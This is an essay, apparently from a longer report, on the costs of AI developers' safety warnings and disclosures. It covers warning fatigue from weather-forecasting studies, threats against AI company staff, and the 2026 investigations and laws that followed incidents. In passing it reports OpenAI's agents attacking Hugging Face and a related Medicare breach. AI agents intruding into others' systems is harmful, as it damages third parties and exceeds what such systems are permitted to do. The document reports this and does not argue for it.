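If a company warns too often, people may not believe it when a warning matters. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can count false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with many and few recent false alarms. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

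Research on hurricanes is more reassuring. In 1996 officials in South Carolina ordered evacuations for two hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that these false alarms had little influence on whether residents would leave next time. People have days to look at forecasts and decide for themselves before a hurricane, but only minutes after a tornado warning. Most AI warnings are more like hurricane warnings, though an urgent software update is closer to a tornado warning.

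Even a warning that is usually wrong can be worth acting on. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it pays on average when the probability of the danger satisfies

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose an overnight software update costs a hospital $5,000 and a successful attack would cost it $500,000. The update is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing an attack. The hospital should therefore act on warnings even if only 2% of them are right, but after seeing the other 98% turn out wrong, its staff might well stop responding.

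Warnings can work better when they state the probability. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Many false alarms made them less likely to follow the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions, probably because people who hear "30%" don't feel misled when the roads stay dry.

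AI developers rarely give probabilities in their warnings. When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it gave none. If later tests had cleared the model, the statement would still have been accurate, but many people would have remembered it as a false alarm. Something similar happened with GPT-2, which critics still bring up.

There is little sign yet that the public has stopped listening. Coxon's post drew a very large audience in September 2026, after years of similar warnings, though many readers may not have believed it or acted on it. Fatigue is better documented among the people who have to repair software. By May, some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

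### Rivals and threats

Nobody has yet shown that disclosure makes rivals hurry. Rivals can also copy a competitor's caution, as OpenAI did when it restricted its own hacking model soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos.

Hostility towards the people who build AI has included threats and a reported attack. Wired reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat that the company linked to someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. On 10 April 2026, according to OpenAI, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then made threats at the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt.

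The first case happened before any of the 2026 disclosures. The second came three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the date alone is not evidence that the announcement provoked it, and the target ran a different company. Most opponents of AI companies protest peacefully. In 2025, for example, some held hunger strikes outside the companies' offices.

These cases give companies a good reason to protect their staff but a poor reason to hide test results, which wouldn't help an attacker find anyone. A company can leave the names of junior staff out of an incident report, keep details of private events off its website, and warn security staff before it publishes alarming news. It should also avoid blaming one person for a failure that several safeguards should have caught.

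### Investigations and laws

Many political events followed the disclosures of 2026, but some had begun earlier. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March, the day cybersecurity shares fell after the Mythos leak. She had signed the first version in December, so the leak can't have been the reason for the law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

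On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Disclosures about the summer's incidents may have changed what the FTC asked about, but outsiders can't tell.

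The link is much clearer in the Senate. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach itself, about two weeks after OpenAI and its outside investigators published their detailed reports. He could not have investigated OpenAI's role without knowing about it. Still, Hawley had already investigated Meta over its chatbots in 2025, so he might have found another reason to question an AI company anyway.

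Rob Bonta's investigation in California and the Australian taskforce also depended on disclosure, because officials learned of the intrusion in each case from OpenAI's report. The intrusions were the underlying cause of the political response, so it would be wrong to blame the report, but OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach did add to the response.

Legislatures can act quickly after a shock. The United States enacted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded police and surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nothing comparable happened with AI in 2026. Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill was still pending 18 months after he introduced it, despite a series of incidents that supported it. Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach by planning a law for 2027, which leaves time for consultation.

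Executives and regulators can move faster than legislatures because they don't need a vote. The closest case to a rushed rule was the US government's 12 June order, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but the company later restored both models, which suggests a narrower order might have been enough. Developers can reduce the risk of such an order by showing officials the results of attacks on a model's safeguards before release, and agreeing with them in advance which discoveries would justify a suspension.
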